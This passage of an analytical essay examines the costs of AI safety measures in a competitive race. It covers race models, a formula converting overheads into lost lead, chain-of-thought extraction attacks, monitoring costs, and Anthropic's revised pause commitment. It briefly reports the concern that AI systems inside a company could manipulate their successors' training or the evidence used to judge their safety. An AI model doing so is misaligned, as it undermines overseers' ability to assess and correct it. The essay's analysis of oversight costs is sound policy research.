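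Withholding a model can slow developers who are trying to catch up, because they can't train their own models on its outputs. This practice, called distillation, can transfer abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless answers about coding and defensive security may teach skills that also apply to attacks. Those skills could therefore still transfer if a developer released the model and blocked only dangerous requests.

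OpenAI has tried to protect the most informative output, a model's hidden chain of thought. In its own tests, automated attackers recovered this reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has updated safeguards. If the protection works as well against real competitors, withholding could stay useful for longer without taking anything away from ordinary users.

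A temporary restriction on a single capability delays users' access to it. The lag becomes permanent if the developer restricts each new generation as it loosens restrictions on the last. OpenAI did roughly this on 5 November, when it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers and gave GPT-6 Cyber to a selected few, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. Under such a policy, every capability eventually reaches the people who need it, but most of them are always working with an older model than the developer has. How much they lose depends on how much each generation improves on the last, so the loss will grow if progress speeds up.

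## How much extra cost a cautious developer can carry in a race

A developer that accepts overheads, pauses and restrictions progresses more slowly, and how much that matters depends on how close its rivals are. Most formal models of AI races imply that a large lead gives a developer room to be careful that a small lead often doesn't. A simple formula converts a compute overhead into days of lost lead, so the overheads developers have measured can be compared with their actual leads.

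### A race in which precautions cost capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

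A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A higher μ represents a lower alignment tax. Complete safety always reduces capability by one point, which is a tenth of the range between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 10, and the whole range if μ is 1.

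Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

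s = μ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least e × n. Two bitter rivals will therefore be completely safe if safety costs no more than half the range in capability. With five, it can cost no more than a fifth.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between them. The second team therefore has no reason to try to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader's maximum safety level is thus equal to its advantage when enmity is 1 and twice its advantage when enmity is 0.5.

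These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But they show that the same safety tax can be harmless in one race and disastrous in another. They also show the paper's most surprising result, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities.

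The model leaves out customers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* replied that teams will need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. This is the optimists' argument about commercial demand, which the formula c − s excludes by assuming that every precaution lowers the score.

### When better performance makes safety harder

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for that possibility. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The results are

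p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ is the size of the safety tax. If θ is high, each gain in performance greatly increases the compute needed to stay equally safe. θ can be zero or negative if buyers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

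In this model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. Against one equal rival, its chance is 50%, and if its performance falls by 20%, its chance falls to 44%. A modest tax therefore reduces a developer's chances only slightly, whereas in the earlier model the developer with the lower score always loses. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a further loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, so a careful developer can still suffer from a careless one's mistake.

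If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Safety therefore improves with scale only if θ is below α/β. Jensen and colleagues conclude that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer if θ is above α/β and more dangerous if θ is below it.

In the same equations, keeping s constant as systems improve requires safety compute to grow in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α). Suppose α equals β and a developer uses 1% as much compute on safety as on performance. If performance compute then grows a thousandfold, the required ratio falls to 0.03% when θ is 0.5, stays at 1% when θ is 1, and rises to 32% when θ is 1.5. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax function could follow any of these patterns.

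Nobody has measured θ for AI agents. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, and their examples of favourable scaling come from Anthropic's early papers on chat assistants. The model's most optimistic inputs therefore come from the same evidence as the optimists' forecast, so the model can't independently support that forecast.

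Compute subsidies provide a second argument that a lead lets a developer spend more on safety. If one developer gets cheap enough compute, its rivals can't compete, and it can spend almost everything on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase risk because they may push the rival to cut corners on safety. In one set of examples, where the subsidised developer paid half price for compute, the safest policy at a high θ was to subsidise nobody. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival can also increase risk. By analogy, a careful company that races to get slightly ahead may not make the race any safer.

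Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, and did not prove that they hold in general. The model also covers only a single decision, whereas real developers choose again every few months and can respond to what their rivals did.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than developers can advance capabilities. Two evenly matched firms both pause if their systems are only slightly ahead of what safety research can support, and both race if their systems are far ahead. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pausing more likely. But if the danger rises linearly with the gap between capabilities and safety research, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as capability research.

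Information about a rival's progress also has a different effect when firms race repeatedly. In a single race, knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners, but in a repeated one, it can also help each firm judge whether the other is still holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, in a model of this kind, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep pacing themselves.

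### Converting an overhead into lost lead

Suppose the compute that developers use grows by a factor of g each year, and that compute alone determines capability. A developer with an overhead of T needs 1 + T times as much compute to match a rival that has no overhead. It will have that much after t years, when g^t = 1 + T, so

delay in years = ln(1 + T) / ln(g).

The table assumes that g is 5, or 15 if better algorithms every year triple what each unit of compute can do. Both values are illustrative.

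| Overhead on all compute | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for Anthropic's weapons classifiers | 2 days | 1 day |
| 20%, as for OpenAI's monitoring | 41 days | 25 days |
| 100%, as when a second model does as much work as the first | 157 days | 93 days |

The 20% row overstates OpenAI's delay because OpenAI monitors only part of its compute. If monitoring adds 6% to the total, as in the earlier example, the delay is 13 days at g = 5 and 8 days at g = 15.

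A constant overhead sets a developer back only once. At 20%, the developer stays about six weeks behind where it would have been. Delays from pauses can add up, so a company that lost 25 days every year, about the length of OpenAI's two main pauses in 2026, could be 75 days behind after three years. The loss might be smaller, because a company can keep buying chips during a pause and use them afterwards.

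An overhead that slows research can also widen a developer's lag over time. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a developer with weaker or slower research agents may improve less each year. If its effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year while its rival's grew fivefold, it would fall about 24 days further behind every year. The formula omits this effect because it assumes that both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate.

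Whether a company can accept a six-week delay depends on how long leads last. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, first place on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands 17 times. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A 41-day delay would use up most of that time, a 25-day delay about half, and a two-day delay hardly any.

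Seven weeks is only a rough measure of a company's lead. A model can lose first place to its own developer's next model, in which case the company is still ahead. The index also can't rank models that developers have built but not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Leads between countries have been longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Rearranged, the formula gives g^L − 1 as the largest overhead that a lead of L years can absorb.

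| Lead | Largest overhead if g = 5 | Largest overhead if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median stay in first place) | 24% | 44% |
| Four months (smallest gap between the US and China) | 71% | 147% |
| Seven months (average gap) | 156% | 385% |

A single American company could therefore lose its place by taking on an overhead that all American companies could take on together without falling behind China. This is a strong reason to share the overhead. But a developer that uses up its whole lead has no margin for surprises, and the gap in 2027 may be smaller than the average since 2023.

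A developer can fall out of first place and still stay in the race. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly during months when it withheld or restricted its best models. Days of delay matter much more if, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the first company to reach some level of capability takes everything.

### Concentrating the cost on risky tasks

Ozzie Gooen's June 2026 post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that costly safeguards add little to the total cost if they apply to few actions. Making 0.1% of actions cost a hundred times as much adds only about 10%. The usual objection, that a competitor without safeguards will charge less, assumes that every action bears the cost. Gooen suggests spending the money on extra checks while an agent works, or on different models chosen for their transparency and tested more heavily. He also imagines a market for very reliable agents,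 and rules that reserve some decisions in AI development for government-approved agents.

Even a 10% overhead matters in a close race. If it applies to the compute that drives progress, the formula above implies that it delays a developer by about three weeks at g = 5 and 13 days at g = 15.

The harder problem is choosing the 0.1%. A commenter asked, "Top n% of what?" and pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen replied that mistakes in a production database, for example, matter more if it belongs to a nuclear weapons programme. He thinks the existing classifiers are mainly used to refuse directly hazardous questions, not to decide how much care a legitimate task needs. He concedes that the proposal would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but he doesn't expect that.

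Gooen lists developing frontier models among the obviously critical tasks, and this work may be more than a tiny share of a frontier developer's activity. Suppose research by agents takes up 20% of a company's compute. Making all of that research cost 100 times as much would add 1,980% to the company's total compute cost. To keep the overhead at 10%, the company could make the research only 1.5 times as expensive, which is closer to the cost of ordinary monitoring than to that of the elaborate precautions Gooen has in mind.

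A company-wide average can also hide a large overhead in one part of the company. Suppose research accounts for 5% of a company's actions and includes all of the critical ones. If 0.1% of all actions are critical, then 2% of research actions are. If each critical action takes 100 times the usual compute, the overhead is about 10% for the whole company but 198% for research. Customers would barely notice, but the research that determines the company's position in the race would need almost three times as much compute.

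Gooen would respond by redesigning the work so that fewer research actions are critical. Agents could read papers, write code and run small experiments under ordinary monitoring, while only an expensive, trusted system could start a large training run, change a monitor or approve new training data. This seems feasible for actions that obviously change something important.

Safety checks are harder to limit to a few critical actions when the risk lies in an AI's judgements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems inside a company could manipulate how it trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to assess their safety. Misleading evidence can build up from many small choices about what to test and report, none of which looks critical. For more advanced systems, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them,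 a state it calls "eyes on everything". This breadth suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to find all of the risk in a small fraction of actions.

The proposal therefore looks most useful for customers' agents, whose dangerous actions, such as deleting a database or sending money, are often rare and easy to recognise. It helps less with automated AI research.

### What carelessness costs

The delay formula compares a careful developer with a rival that takes no precautions and never suffers for it. In practice, a careless developer can lose time, customers and staff after an accident.

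The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes such accidents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, explains the rules. In each round, two companies each choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step at a cost, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end takes the prize, and tied companies share it. Unsafe choices raise a company's risk, up to a maximum of p, of a private setback that wipes out its winnings.

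Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each. If one of them always plays unsafe instead, it can expect 121.6 × (1 − p), which is more than 59 unless p is above 51.5%. If both play unsafe, neither gains by switching to safe alone until p exceeds about 92%. Between 51.5% and 92%, each company does best by copying the other, so the race can settle with both safe or both unsafe. This analysis considers only companies that never change their approach.

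Unsafe play is 50% faster in this comparison, but because both companies start level, an advantage of 1% would also put the careless one in front every time. The leader takes the whole prize, so even a very low alignment tax could decide the winner. The AI market hasn't worked that way so far, since many models have taken the lead in turn and their developers have all stayed in business.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of how much an accident can delay a developer. The pause was about as long as the delay that the formula gives for a 6% overhead on all compute at g = 5, and OpenAI then had to introduce heavier monitoring as well. If that monitoring would have added about 6% to compute use from the start, going without it saved OpenAI little time, if any.

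A developer may also lose time if experienced researchers resign because they no longer trust it, although nobody has published an estimate of the delay. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that two Anthropic employees resigned within weeks of each other in 2026. Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies might build systems they couldn't control, and Jon Benton said companies were underinvesting in safety.

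Still, these penalties are far smaller than the one that makes safe play stable in the game, which is a 51.5% chance of losing everything. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the break-in. Penalties also don't always fall on the least careful company. The US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, for example. And a company can't lose more than it has, while a serious enough disaster would mostly harm people outside it. Accidents make carelessness less attractive, but probably not enough to remove the advantage of cutting corners.

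### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

From 2023, Anthropic's policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

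Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all close competitors can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic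 promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

This is close to what the models predict. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be as safe as its lead allows, and in the game with setbacks, a company can be safe if its rival is too. A median stay of seven weeks in first place suggests that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead, so its promise to wait may rarely apply.

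Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The new policy didn't weaken any safeguard already in use.

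Williams and Freund also say that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company that expects safety to be expensive has a reason to underestimate the danger, and its reported safety costs will then look lower than they should.

Anthropic's change to its pledge is fairly good evidence of what one leading developer expects safety to cost. The company had already made its weapons classifiers very cheap, yet it concluded that meeting some of its future standards on its own would cost too much. One of those standards, protecting its models from theft by governments, is a security measure that would be expensive even if the models were perfectly aligned. Anthropic also benefits commercially from a looser promise, but it would have had little reason to rewrite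 the pledge if it expected all future safeguards to cost 1%.

Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more positive, partly because it requires regular public reports on risk. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic did pause some of its training that summer without a binding pledge, but only for weeks, so this doesn't show what the company would do if safety required a much longer pause.

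### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down together when safeguards can't keep up. According to Business Standard, he thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. By the formula above, a one-year delay is equivalent to a 400% overhead at g = 5, and a two-year delay to 2,400%. A company with a lead of weeks or months could not delay that long alone and stay in front, but if every company slowed by the same amount, they would all keep their relative positions.

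Amodei's main rivals agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four biggest AI companies as endorsing safety over growth "even at a cost". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, connected the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

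Others were less convinced. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but said a handful of companies must not control AI. An agreement among market leaders to slow down could protect their position as well as the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves.

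An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei asked for exemptions from that law, and Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work on shared safety measures. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint uses the companies' own public statements to allege an agreement to slow AI. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Companies that try to share the cost of caution may therefore face legal costs too.

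The US government has instead pursued a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the accord's requirements, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

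If the companies keep to these dates, they will all pay for some monitoring that a less careful rival might otherwise have skipped, so the cost won't put any of them at much of a disadvantage to the others. But the milestones don't set a common pace of development, and they don't apply to Chinese developers. A signatory that decides its next model needs six more months of safety work would still have to take that time while its competitors continued.
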